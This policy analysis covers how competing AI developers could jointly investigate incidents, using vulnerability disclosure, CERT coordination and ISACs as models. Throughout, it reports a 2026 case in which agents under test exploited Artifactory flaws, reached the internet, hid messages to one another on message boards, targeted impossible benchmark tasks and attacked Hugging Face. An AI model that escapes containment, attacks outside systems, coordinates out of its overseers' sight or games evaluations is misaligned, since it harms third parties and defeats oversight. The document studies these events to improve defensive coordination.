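In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competing AI companies should get special protection if they agreed to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. It doesn't name the respondents or give their number. Still, one might have expected a business lobby to publish more support for an exemption.

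Several respondents thought the rule of reason could already deal with legitimate cooperation. One recalled that industries had often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought developers had shown they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation in advance. An exemption also seemed likely to become outdated, since Congress might lock in rules that would soon no longer suit the technology.

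The respondent with the sharpest objection drew on the *Professional Engineers* case. If agencies could excuse harm to competition because an agreement made AI safer, the respondent argued, they would have to weigh benefits they know little about, and other industries would soon ask them to weigh jobs or the environment. This is a good argument against letting the agencies approve a slowdown, but a much weaker one against a joint investigation, which developers can usually defend as a way to make better products.

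### Precautions for a joint investigation

The easiest protection is a written scope that names the incident, lists the evidence each developer will bring and excludes prices, costs, customers, unreleased products and launch dates. The developers should send engineers and security staff, not people who set prices or plan releases. An antitrust lawyer should attend, keep the discussion to the agenda and stop it if it strays. The lawyer's presence makes an unlawful exchange less likely, though it doesn't make one lawful. Minutes of the meeting will help the developers if somebody later alleges a conspiracy.

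An intermediary can receive the raw evidence and pass on only what the other developers need. It has to remove commercial information first, because the legal risk depends on what it passes on, as the oil companies found in *Todd v. Exxon*.

Combining figures helps if there are enough contributors. Suppose two developers report the average cost of their failed training runs. Each can double the average, subtract its own cost and learn its rival's. With *n* contributors, a developer whose own figure is *x* can work out that the others' average is

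(*nA* − *x*)/(*n* − 1),

where *A* is the published average. Until 2023, US agencies had a safe harbour for certain surveys in health care. It required a third party to run the survey, data more than three months old, and at least five contributors, none of which could account for more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies have withdrawn it, but lawyers still find the numbers a useful guide. A group of three AI developers would fail the test, so it should leave costs out altogether.

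Delay also makes commercial information less useful to a competitor, but warnings should not be delayed in the same way. The developers can tell each other the cause of a containment failure within hours and wait several months before publishing anything that might reveal their budgets or plans.

Each developer should then decide on its remedies separately and record its reasons. It can read the joint findings, consult its own staff and announce what it will do, but it should not ask its rivals beforehand what they will do or make its decision depend on theirs. If the investigators believe only a simultaneous halt would work, they can recommend that a government order one.

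A formal contract may bring some extra protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires US courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss, rather than triple that amount, for companies that notify the authorities. Just Security argues that the act will rarely help with AI risks because researchers need to cooperate quickly and informally. That is true of an urgent warning, but a joint investigation lasting several weeks would need a contract anyway, and much of its work could qualify as the systematic study of observable facts. The act doesn't protect agreements to delay releases in the same way.

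Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2014 it told CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge the company's planned platform, where companies could share reports of cyberattacks. The FTC gives advisory opinions, and the European Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions. None of these would bind a private plaintiff. The Justice Department may also decline to say what it will do, which could leave the developers more worried than before.

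The letters often take months, which is too long for developers that have just discovered a break-in. Developers would do better to request a letter in advance for a standing procedure for investigating incidents, and to leave any agreement to stop testing or delay releases out of the request.

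## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure: telling those who can fix a flaw

Technology companies already warn their competitors about dangerous faults without asking the Justice Department first. Google's security researchers, for example, regularly report flaws to Apple and Microsoft. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and the details come out on an agreed date.

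AI developers could learn from coordinated vulnerability disclosure because it lets rivals exchange very sensitive technical information and still ends in publication. It works well for software defects, including some that OpenAI's agents exploited in 2026, but much less well for the behaviour of the agents.

### From discovery to publication

The process has two main parties. The finder discovers the flaw and may be an independent researcher, a customer or a competitor. The vendor makes or maintains the software and is usually the only one that can fix the flaw for everyone.

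The finder of a flaw collects enough evidence for someone else to reproduce it, then writes privately to the vendor's security team. The report names the affected version and often proposes a publication date. The vendor confirms the flaw by reproducing it, judges how serious it is, and checks which other versions share it. It then writes and tests a repair, sometimes with the finder's help. Both sides keep the flaw confidential until the agreed date, an arrangement called an embargo.

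Finally, the vendor releases the repair with a notice of what customers should install. The flaw usually gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the entry can credit the finder. Finders care about credit because they are often unpaid and it helps them get work.

Two international standards describe the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the vendor's dealings with outsiders, including how it receives reports and publishes notices. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to releasing the repair. That work includes looking for a flaw's root cause and for the same mistake elsewhere in the vendor's products. Neither standard sets a fixed deadline for repairs.

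### Why finders set deadlines

In the 1990s, many finders complained that vendors ignored private reports or threatened the people who sent them. Some finders began publishing flaws immediately, often on the Bugtraq mailing list. They argued that customers had a right to protect themselves and that vendors acted only when embarrassed. Vendors replied that attackers read the list too, and that most customers could do little without a fix. They wanted finders to stay silent until a fix was ready, however long that took.

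Immediate publication helps attackers first, but indefinite secrecy gives the vendor little reason to hurry and leaves customers exposed to any attacker who has found the same flaw. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment once a flaw was public. The compromise was to report the flaw privately but set a date for publication, which gives the vendor time without letting it delay forever.

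The best-known deadline is the 90 days that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors to repair a flaw. If the vendor releases a repair within that time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so it would publish on day 50 for a flaw repaired on day 20 (Google Project Zero, 2019). Otherwise, it publishes on day 90. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days.

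Google's Project Zero has changed its disclosure rules several times. According to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, it once let its researchers publish as soon as a flaw was fixed, then tried waiting the full 90 days to encourage thorough repairs and give customers time to install them. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, and names the vendor, the product and the deadline. The trial addresses delays that arise when one company builds another's component into its product. Willis points out that even after the component's maker fixes a flaw, users aren't safe until they install the update.

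Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the trial. One reason for caution is that Google competes with many of the vendors it names, and an announcement without details can worry those vendors' customers.

AI is now putting pressure on the 90 days. An essay excerpted by OODA Loop in May 2026 argues that AI has cut the time needed to find and exploit flaws to almost nothing, so vendors should repair every critical flaw immediately. The argument depends on how soon somebody else will find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in a secret collection each year. At a steady rate, the chance over 90 days is

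1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365),

or about 1.4%. If AI made rediscovery fifty times as fast (an invented figure), the chance would be about 50%, and a 90-day embargo would be hard to defend.

But vendors need time to write fixes, and AI can find flaws faster than vendors can fix them. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in May that one AI model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, more than 99% of which were still unfixed. Publishing them all at once would help attackers more than anyone else.

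### OpenAI's report to JFrog

OpenAI made a disclosure of this kind about Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages, before it knew about the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory in the environment where it trained and tested agents.

On 6 July, OpenAI reported to JFrog the flaw that had let agents take control of that copy of Artifactory. Its responders had found the evidence only the day before, so the report was prompt by the usual standard, which counts from when a person discovers the flaw. But the agents had already been using the flaw for ten days. They had also used another flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May, and OpenAI mentions no report to JFrog before July.

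JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praises OpenAI for reporting the flaws immediately. JFrog released fixes for all customers and protected those on its cloud service itself, but customers running their own copies had to upgrade them themselves. Those customers brought in about 47% of its revenue in the second quarter, according to figures that JFrog (2026) gave investors on 6 August. Attackers can move quickly before customers upgrade. Kovacs (2026), in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild*, reported that attackers had begun exploiting a later Artifactory flaw days after its publication.

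The companies' dates don't quite match. JFrog has not said when it received OpenAI's first report. Its chief executive told investors that the company had been dealing with the matter for "the past two weeks", or only since about 23 July. OpenAI found and reported more flaws after the Hugging Face intrusion, so he was probably talking about those.

OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Neither company has published the report, so outsiders can't tell whether it mentioned that AI agents had found the flaw. It probably didn't explain that the agents were cooperating, since by OpenAI's account its incident-response leaders were still unaware of the message board, although some responders had noticed it on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the board by 6 July. Both accounts could be true, because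 rebuilding the software could have removed the messages without the leaders knowing what they meant.

On 8 July, agents created another message board by a different method and got back onto the internet through a different flaw. JFrog could have fully fixed the first flaw and still not prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The table shows when others learned facts that might have helped them.

| Who needed to know | What they needed to know | When they learned it |
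|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Artifactory had a flaw | 6 July |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably behind its intrusion | 20 July |
| Other companies running Artifactory | They should upgrade | By 27 July |
| Other AI developers | OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages since May | 5 August |

OpenAI first publicly named Artifactory a week after it admitted that its models were responsible, according to Fortune (2026). It's reasonable to withhold a product's name until customers can get a fix, but that doesn't explain why other AI developers didn't hear about the messages until August. OpenAI could have described the messages without naming any product or flaw.

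JFrog told investors that it had four leading AI laboratories as customers. Its repairs may therefore have reached some of OpenAI's competitors before they knew that agents could use shared software to work together. JFrog could not have warned them about that, because only OpenAI had the transcripts.

The public records of the flaws don't mention agents either. *Before the Hugging Face Breach* found at least three Artifactory entries, published on 27 July, that credited OpenAI researchers, though neither company had confirmed that these were the flaws the agents had used. Another entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921*, names an OpenAI employee as the finder and lists the source of the discovery as "unknown", although the catalogue's format allows a tool to be credited. If an agent found that flaw, an engineer at another laboratory couldn't learn that from the entry.

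### When the flaw is in a model's behaviour

Coordinated disclosure would work well for some of what went wrong with OpenAI's agents. The test they were taking, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. The test's makers had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI could send a list of the 198 tasks to the makers and to every other developer that uses ExploitGym, and they could check the tasks and remove any broken ones.

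The agents' willingness to attack outsiders is much harder to report than a software flaw, which belongs to particular versions of a program and which an engineer can usually reproduce. A tendency such as recklessness shows up in only some runs, and it may have no single root cause, as with the biased reasoning of Claude Mythos 5.

Even identifying the affected version is difficult. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The same model might therefore be dangerous in a laboratory test and fairly safe in a product, so a useful report would have to describe the instructions and software as well as the model.

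#### What "fixed" would mean

Retraining can make misconduct rarer without ending it. OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models, and that it aims to make the behavior less common and catch what remains. In a hypothetical case where an agent attacks an outside system in one run out of 50 and retraining cuts this to one in 5,000, a developer that makes 100,000 runs should still expect about 20 attacks.

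"Fixed" would therefore have to mean that the rate is below an agreed limit in stated conditions. If a developer makes *n* independent runs and sees no attacks, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To claim a rate below one in 5,000, it would need about 15,000 runs without an attack. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those it tested. A developer eager to release its model also shouldn't decide alone what rate is acceptable.

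A developer that can't repair a model can withdraw it. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main research model's family by 23 July, but it found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. Withdrawal is a stronger remedy than retraining, but it works only if the developer can find all the copies.

Programmers keep making the same kinds of mistake, and repairing one program does nothing for the others. The software industry therefore catalogues general types of weakness, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), separately from individual flaws. Reward hacking is more like a type of weakness than a single flaw. Developers could report each broken training task as a defect and study the underlying tendency separately, because no single repair will end it.

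#### Who the "affected vendor" would be

For most software flaws, the affected vendor is whoever maintains the code. For a model's misconduct, it is certainly the developer that trained the model, but rivals that train in similar ways may have the same problem without knowing it. Companies that build products on the model also need to know. *Policy Pulse* raises this difficulty for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards of many models, and asks how an embargo would work when the flaw affects "every API consumer", meaning every business that connects its software to a model. An embargo with thousands of members would not last long. (Makers of processors and operating systems faced a smaller version of this problem with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, and such cases often need a neutral coordinator.)

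A developer could instead send its competitors a test scenario and a rule for scoring the results. Any developer whose model misbehaved more often than an agreed rate would count as affected. Each competitor could run the test privately, and the sender would not have to reveal how it trains its models. A clean result would not prove much, though, because a model might behave well in one scenario and recklessly in others.

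Developers' current policies do not go this far. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws Anthropic finds in open-source software and in other software it has permission to examine. Read literally, it doesn't cover a flaw that an agent finds while examining a commercial product without permission, and it isn't meant for reporting Claude's own misconduct to OpenAI or Google.

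### What happens to reports of AI flaws

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when outsiders report problems with AI systems. They compared 12 reporting systems, including forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, systems run by government and cybersecurity bodies, and public databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers and 14 were academics.

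They found that the systems collect very different information. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while one run by MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. A researcher who finds a problem in several companies' models must usually fill in a separate form for each, and many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know the forms existed.

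Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. Their summary chart does credit eight of the 12 systems with sharing and coordination, including three of the four run by developers, but a policy can provide for coordination without requiring a developer to tell its rivals. The study compared forms and policies and gathered experts' views, so it could easily have missed private exchanges between companies. Still, if developers were routinely passing on reports, some of the experts would probably know about it.

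To make sharing easier, the team built an open-source reporting form, also called FLARE-AI. It has only six required fields and lets the reporter send the same report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The team has tried early versions with security researchers but has not yet shown that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

FLARE-AI mainly helps outsiders who have noticed a problem. OpenAI's security staff needed to recognise that they had something to report and to want their competitors to know it. They hardly needed a better form to contact their counterparts at Anthropic.

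### What a joint investigation could borrow

Developers could adopt the practice of private notice almost unchanged. A developer that finds a leak in a shared test could tell everyone who uses the test before publishing anything. They should not apply the 90 days to this warning, because agents can do a lot of damage in that time. A deadline makes more sense for the public findings, so that no participant can delay them indefinitely. The investigators could also copy Project Zero's trial and announce within a week what they are investigating, who is taking part and when they will publish.

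Credit would help too, particularly credit for staff who notice a problem early. Someone on the OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in May might have pressed harder for an investigation if the company rewarded such discoveries. Credit is easy to give, but it won't persuade a developer that expects a lawsuit to share its findings.

Legal protection for people who find flaws in good faith is harder to transfer to AI incident investigations. Security researchers need it because testing another company's software can break computer-crime or copyright law. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime statute. Campaigners want more protection, and in September 2026 *Policy Pulse* was covering a proposed reform of Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the renewal of four exemptions from US copyright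 law.

These protections generally assume a researcher who tries to avoid harm. A developer whose agents have broken into a stranger's systems may be honest about the flaws the agents found, but it is also responsible for the agents. Excusing the break-in because the developer reported it would be unfair to the victim. Competitors could make a narrower promise not to use one another's reports in advertising or in lawsuits between themselves. They could also protect employees who raise concerns in good faith.

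Vulnerability disclosure has no procedure for investigating the finder. JFrog had to find out what was wrong with Artifactory, but it had no reason to ask how OpenAI had trained its agents or why nobody had stopped them. According to The Decoder, METR would ask about the training and whether the misconduct emerged suddenly. An investigator would also want to know why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, and why the company restarted its cybersecurity tests the day after it wrote to JFrog.

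## CERT coordination: a neutral go-between for several companies

JFrog could repair Artifactory by itself, but when one flaw affects many companies' products, someone has to identify the companies, tell them all, and persuade whichever finishes its repair first not to expose the rest. A computer emergency response team (CERT) often takes on this job. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has been a go-between for competing technology companies since 1988.

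### The Morris worm

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It hit about 6,000 machines, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). Two officials at DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the programmers at Berkeley and MIT who were trying to stop it. Neither wanted to do that again, and one proposed a permanent team.

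DARPA set up a coordination centre within six weeks. DARPA (1988) argued that computers and networks had become so varied that no single organisation could keep enough experts to respond alone. The centre would therefore maintain a list of contacts and coordinate experts who worked elsewhere. Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the host institute's magazine, said that the hardest problems in an emergency were often communication and coordination, not technology.

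### How a case runs

Someone who finds a flaw usually turns to CERT/CC because the vendor won't answer or there are too many vendors to handle. CERT/CC's analysts check the report and may decline the case if the flaw is minor or they are short of time. If they accept it, they contact the vendor, help test a fix, and warn other companies that build the product into their own products. They circulate a draft notice a week or two before publication. CERT/CC then publishes a single notice, called a Vulnerability Note, on the agreed day, and the companies usually publish their own.

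By default, CERT/CC discloses a flaw 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor, whether or not a repair exists. It can publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair means changing a technical standard. A vendor can't delay publication by ignoring the messages. Most of CERT/CC's leverage comes from this rule, which it announced only in 2000 (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). Some people thought 45 days was too long. Government Technology quoted one critic, Paller, as saying that the delay helped "the bad guys", though he conceded that CERT/CC could hardly please both camps.

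Two other rules would suit a joint investigation. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre posts a vendor's statement even when the vendor disagrees with the centre's assessment, so readers can see both positions in one document. Reporting a flaw to CERT/CC also leaves the finder free to publish at any time.

For years CERT/CC dealt with each company separately. Tyzenhaus, the leader of its disclosure team, admitted in the slides *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018) that this "does not scale". Staff worried about whom they had missed and had to work with companies whose disclosure policies conflicted. Tyzenhaus proposed a private online space where vendors could talk to one another and latecomers could read the earlier discussion.

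In 2020, CERT/CC opened VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a shared online space for vendors and the people who find vulnerabilities, known as finders. Both need an account, and a vendor without one can't see the reports or take part, according to CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions*. Vendors and finders can expect an answer from CERT/CC within three days. AI developers could use a similar system to compare logs, and their antitrust lawyers would then have a complete record of what the rivals told one another there.

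The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, wrote *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) for cases with many vendors. The guidelines recommend that companies get to know their peers before anything goes wrong, that one coordinator take the lead if several are involved, and that sharing groups consider expelling members who leak. The guidelines also acknowledge that a vendor may keep a flaw from its peers to gain an advantage.

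Peers can miss a shared flaw without any such motive. FIRST gives the example of httpoxy, a flaw in the way many web servers handle requests. Programmers first found it in 2001 and rediscovered it many times, but nobody checked whether other companies' software had it too. A wide search took place only in 2016, after somebody found an attack in use, and it turned up enough affected products to fill 14 entries in the public catalogue. The same could easily happen with reward hacking if each developer repairs its own training tasks and assumes the problem is local.

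### Meltdown and Spectre

The hardest test of secrecy among rivals began in 2017 with the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre. Modern processors save time by predicting what work comes next and starting it early. The flaws let an attacker use traces of this early work to read passwords and other data from memory that should have been off limits. They affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, and so nearly every computer and phone. On a shared cloud server, one customer could potentially read another's data.

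Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero found the flaws in April 2017 and reported them to the three chip companies on 1 June, according to Taipei Times (2018). Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have expired at the end of August, but after consulting the companies, Google extended the embargo to 9 January 2018, 222 days after the report. Intel (2018) explained in a letter to Congress that a core group developed the fixes, and that Intel then told selected computer makers and cloud companies only what they needed to install them.

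| Date | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm, from Google; Microsoft soon afterwards, from Intel |
| Later in 2017 | Selected customers of Intel, including Lenovo and Alibaba |
| 13 December | Two groups of outside researchers, who had found Meltdown themselves, hear from Intel that others had already reported it |
| Some time before 3 January 2018 | Huawei; the US government, from IBM and (by its own account) Arm |
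| 3 January | CERT/CC, the US government's own response team US-CERT, many smaller cloud companies and the public |
| 9 January | The planned date |

#### How the embargo broke

Outsiders discovered the secret through the repairs, because changes to Linux, the operating system on most servers, are made in public. Researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria had written a Linux patch for a lesser problem, and in the autumn they noticed engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft working hard on it, sometimes without saying why. Amazon found that one patch made certain operations take about 400% longer, yet still wanted every Linux user to have it. The Graz team concluded that the companies must be hiding something much worse. On 3 December the team tested an attack, which worked. The security company Cyberus made the same discovery independently at about the same time. Intel took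 more than a week to answer either group and was at first reluctant to let them help.

On 2 January the technology site The Register reported that Intel's chips had a serious flaw. Google published details of the flaw the next day, six days earlier than planned. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) attributed the early release to press reports and growing speculation, which raised the risk that attackers would work out how to exploit the flaw.

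The companies spent a frantic day and night trying to agree on what to say. The Taipei Times cites a person familiar with the events as saying that Intel then stopped consulting its partners. Shortly before Intel's press call, AMD put out its own statement saying that its products were at little or no risk. The rivals had kept a secret together for seven months, but they stopped coordinating within hours once customers were paying attention. Developers in a joint investigation would benefit from agreeing on a short holding statement at the start, before anyone knows whose model will fare worst.

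Organisations that were not warned about Meltdown and Spectre had trouble responding. CERT/CC learned of the flaws when the public websites about them went live, according to a Verge article reposted on the Chinese site Juejin, and its first notice said that the only solution was to replace the processor. That was poor advice for most people, and a call from Intel could have prevented it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been preparing their cloud services for months, while smaller competitors started from nothing. Six of them, including DigitalOcean and OVH, quickly began sharing what they knew, as Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* reports. Exoscale, another provider that joined them, complained in its *Update on Spectre and Meltdown mitigations* that Intel had "left just about everybody in the dark".

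#### What Congress and the companies said

Later that month a House committee wrote to seven companies, questioning both this embargo and embargoes on security flaws in general (SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Raise Questions About Disclosure of CPU Flaws* (2018) quotes the letter). The companies replied that they had followed normal industry practice. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018) reports that none of the seven had told CERT/CC or US-CERT beforehand. Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the flaws became public early, before it had done so.

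Senators were angrier at a hearing in July. They had established that Huawei knew about the flaws before the public did. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018) quotes one senator calling the failure to tell the government "baffling and also inexcusable". Intel declined to testify. Senator Maggie Hassan suggested requiring the government's suppliers to report such flaws promptly to the Department of Homeland Security, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* (2018). The criticism seems to have had some effect even without a new law. When researchers found more variants that spring, several companies told the government more than a month before publication.

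CERT/CC's verdict was milder, although it was among the organisations left out. Manion (2018), its head of vulnerability analysis, called the process "reasonably successful" in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, because competitors had cooperated and the big providers had protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had worried too much about leaks. Hurried repairs made some computers unstable and stopped others from starting, and one early update for Windows 7 accidentally let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion blamed this partly on the complexity of the flaws and partly on a lack of warning.

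Intel argued that telling more companies would not have produced fixes any faster. That is probably true of designing the fixes, since DigitalOcean couldn't have rewritten Intel's software. But with two weeks' notice, DigitalOcean could have had staff ready to test and install them.

### Whom to include

Every participant added to an embargo can help with the repair, or at least prepare for it, and every participant might leak. Suppose each has a chance *q* of leaking in any month, independently of the others. With *n* participants over *t* months, the chance of at least one leak is

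1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nt*).

If *q* is 1% (an invented figure), ten companies that keep a secret for seven months have about a 50% chance of a leak. If they published after 45 days instead, 46 companies could take part at the same risk. This fits Manion's advice that broader cases need shorter embargoes.

The real figure for *q* must usually be much lower, because Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. But the formula omits the ways the Meltdown secret got out, which were visible repairs and outsiders making the same discovery. Both become more likely over time, even if few companies know the secret.

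Manion would tell companies in the order in which they can help, starting with the makers of the faulty part, then companies whose products depend on it and, in rare cases, large service providers and operators of critical infrastructure. A coordinator may have to wait to tell a company that has a policy of publishing quickly. This order is sensible, but somebody has to apply it to competitors. CERT/CC's *Working with Others* describes embargoes in which existing members choose whom to add, and newcomers accept the terms already agreed. This makes decisions quick, but it also lets the largest companies decide whether their smaller rivals get a warning, which is one of the better arguments for giving the choice to a neutral coordinator.

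Deciding whether to tell governments about a flaw early is difficult because they both buy from the companies and regulate them, and may even want to use the flaw for spying. Vendors told vulnerability coordinators like Manion that one reason to leave governments out was fairness, since vendors would otherwise have to choose which governments to tell. Senators disliked that Huawei learned of a chip flaw early, but a company that makes phones with the faulty chip needs the fix, whatever its nationality. AI developers would face the same argument over whether to warn Chinese competitors whose agents might behave in the same dangerous ways.

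For most of the 2026 incidents, though, secrecy matters less than it did for Meltdown, a processor flaw that attackers could have exploited if it had leaked early. If word had got out in June that OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages, OpenAI would have been embarrassed, but few attackers could have used the news. A warning like that could go to every developer, large or small, without an embargo.

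### CERT/CC's experience with AI

CERT/CC has handled AI flaws for several years, and staff including Allen Householder described the lessons in a 2024 paper, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. Ordinary coordination works well when the flaw is in the hardware or software around a model. In September 2023, the security company Trail of Bits reported to CERT/CC a flaw in graphics processors that could let an attacker read another user's conversation with an AI model. The case involved Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Intel and other competitors, and the flaw was made public the following January. Trail of Bits said Apple didn't reply until three days before publication, despite repeated attempts to reach it through CERT/CC.

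CERT coordination suits flaws in the models themselves less well. In 2020 CERT/CC published a notice that a whole family of machine-learning classifiers could be tricked into wrong answers, so there was no particular vendor to issue a fix. In April 2025 it published another on jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several rivals, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is closer to what a joint investigation needs, because one neutral body told competitors about a weakness they shared. But a jailbreak requires a person to attack the model, and CERT/CC didn't have to find out how each company had trained its chatbot.

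In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which absorbed US-CERT, published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. CISA and CERT/CC both accept reports about any developer's systems, but the 2026 comparison by Longpre and colleagues shows that their forms cover different kinds of report. CERT/CC's form covers vulnerabilities, accepts anonymous reports and can lead to publication. CISA's form covers security incidents, requires 18 to 20 fields compared with CERT/CC's 13, and has no route to publication. The attack on Hugging Face would count as a security incident. A model that reasons recklessly but doesn't break into anything would, strictly speaking, fit neither form.

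Two of CERT's staff helped write the FLARE-AI paper, so the centre's role in AI cases may grow. But Longpre and colleagues found that fewer AI researchers than software security experts knew about CERT, CISA and MITRE. Neither CERT/CC nor CISA appears to have acted as a go-between for the developers in the incidents of summer 2026. Irregular came closest when it passed word of the problem from one customer to another, but it had built the faulty tests, so it could hardly be neutral.

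### The limits of a go-between

FIRST defines a coordinator as an "optional participant", and in 2017 the chip companies chose not to involve CERT/CC. CERT/CC can publish what it knows, but it can't make a company hand over records or let its engineers be interviewed, and it doesn't assign fault. According to Manion, researchers had discussed the danger behind Meltdown and Spectre as early as 1995, and one of Spectre's discoverers told the Taipei Times that chip makers had focused on performance, not security. A notice about which processors need an update doesn't explain why nobody acted on the earlier work.

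Defenders of CERT/CC's limited role could argue that companies talk to it because it doesn't judge them, and this argument has some merit. An engineer who expects blame will consult a lawyer before replying. FIRST notes that vendors can refuse to work with coordinators that have a history of publishing without agreement. Manion also warned that involving governments might put vendors off.

Despite CERT/CC's modesty, however, the companies did not contact it in 2017. They said they feared leaks, not blame, and they already knew how to reach one another. There are only a few leading AI developers, so they too hardly need CERT/CC's list of contacts. They lack a go-between with no product to sell, who can decide which competitors to warn and will publish on the agreed day if one of them stalls.

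A coordinator could act as a go-between for AI incidents now. Giving the same body the job of finding fault would be a mistake, because developers would then edit their warnings as carefully as they edit evidence. An investigator with the power to compel evidence should collect its own, and use the coordinator's case file only if the companies agree to release it.

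## Industry information-sharing centres: warnings among members

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) operates all year, whereas CERT/CC usually gets involved after someone reports a flaw to it. Companies in one industry join an ISAC, pay dues and warn one another about threats, often within hours and usually in confidence. American banks have done this since 1999. The leading AI developers have had a smaller arrangement since March 2025, though it is unclear whether it helped them in the summer of 2026.

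### A voluntary scheme from 1998

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton issued a directive on protecting the systems the country depends on, such as electricity, banking and telecommunications. Most of these systems belonged to private companies, which Clinton preferred to persuade rather than order to act. The White House text calls market incentives "the first choice" and reserves regulation for serious market failures.

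President Clinton told officials to encourage the creation of a centre that would gather information from companies and pass it to industry and a new threat centre at the FBI, according to an abstract from the Office of Justice Programs. NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications, says the centre would first "sanitize" the information, which mainly means removing details that identify the source company. In practice, each industry set up its own centre, and telecommunications had one by early 2000.

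The directive named the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a possible model for the ISACs. The agency publishes bulletins and sends investigators to outbreaks, but the ISACs adopted only the practice of publishing bulletins.

It was unclear whether companies would take part. Nearly three years later, the Congressional Research Service (2001) still listed the private sector's "ability and willingness" to share information with the government among the open questions.

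### How the banks' centre works

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a non-profit whose members operate in 75 countries and hold $100 trillion in assets, according to Credly's *FS-ISAC*. It admits banks, insurers, exchanges, payment companies and some of their suppliers. Members elect the board from among themselves. FS-ISAC bases a firm's annual dues on the firm's exposure to cyber risk, which it judges by factors such as assets and revenue.

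A bank that notices an attack can submit a report. FS-ISAC's analysts combine it with reports from other members, governments and commercial suppliers, then send an alert. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, the alert doesn't name the firm that supplied the information. Analysts also brief members by telephone twice a month, and regional committees set the current threat level. Members can also receive an automated feed, so a bank's software can block a malicious address before anyone has read the alert.

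Whoever supplies a warning marks how widely it may be shared, using a set of colours called the Traffic Light Protocol. The table gives the standard meaning of each colour, with invented examples from AI.

| Colour | Who may receive the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people in the conversation | An excerpt from a transcript |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation, and clients that need to know | A list of faulty tasks in a test that several developers use |
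| Green | The wider professional community, but not the public | A warning that agents have been leaving one another messages |
| Clear | Anyone | An announcement that an incident has happened |

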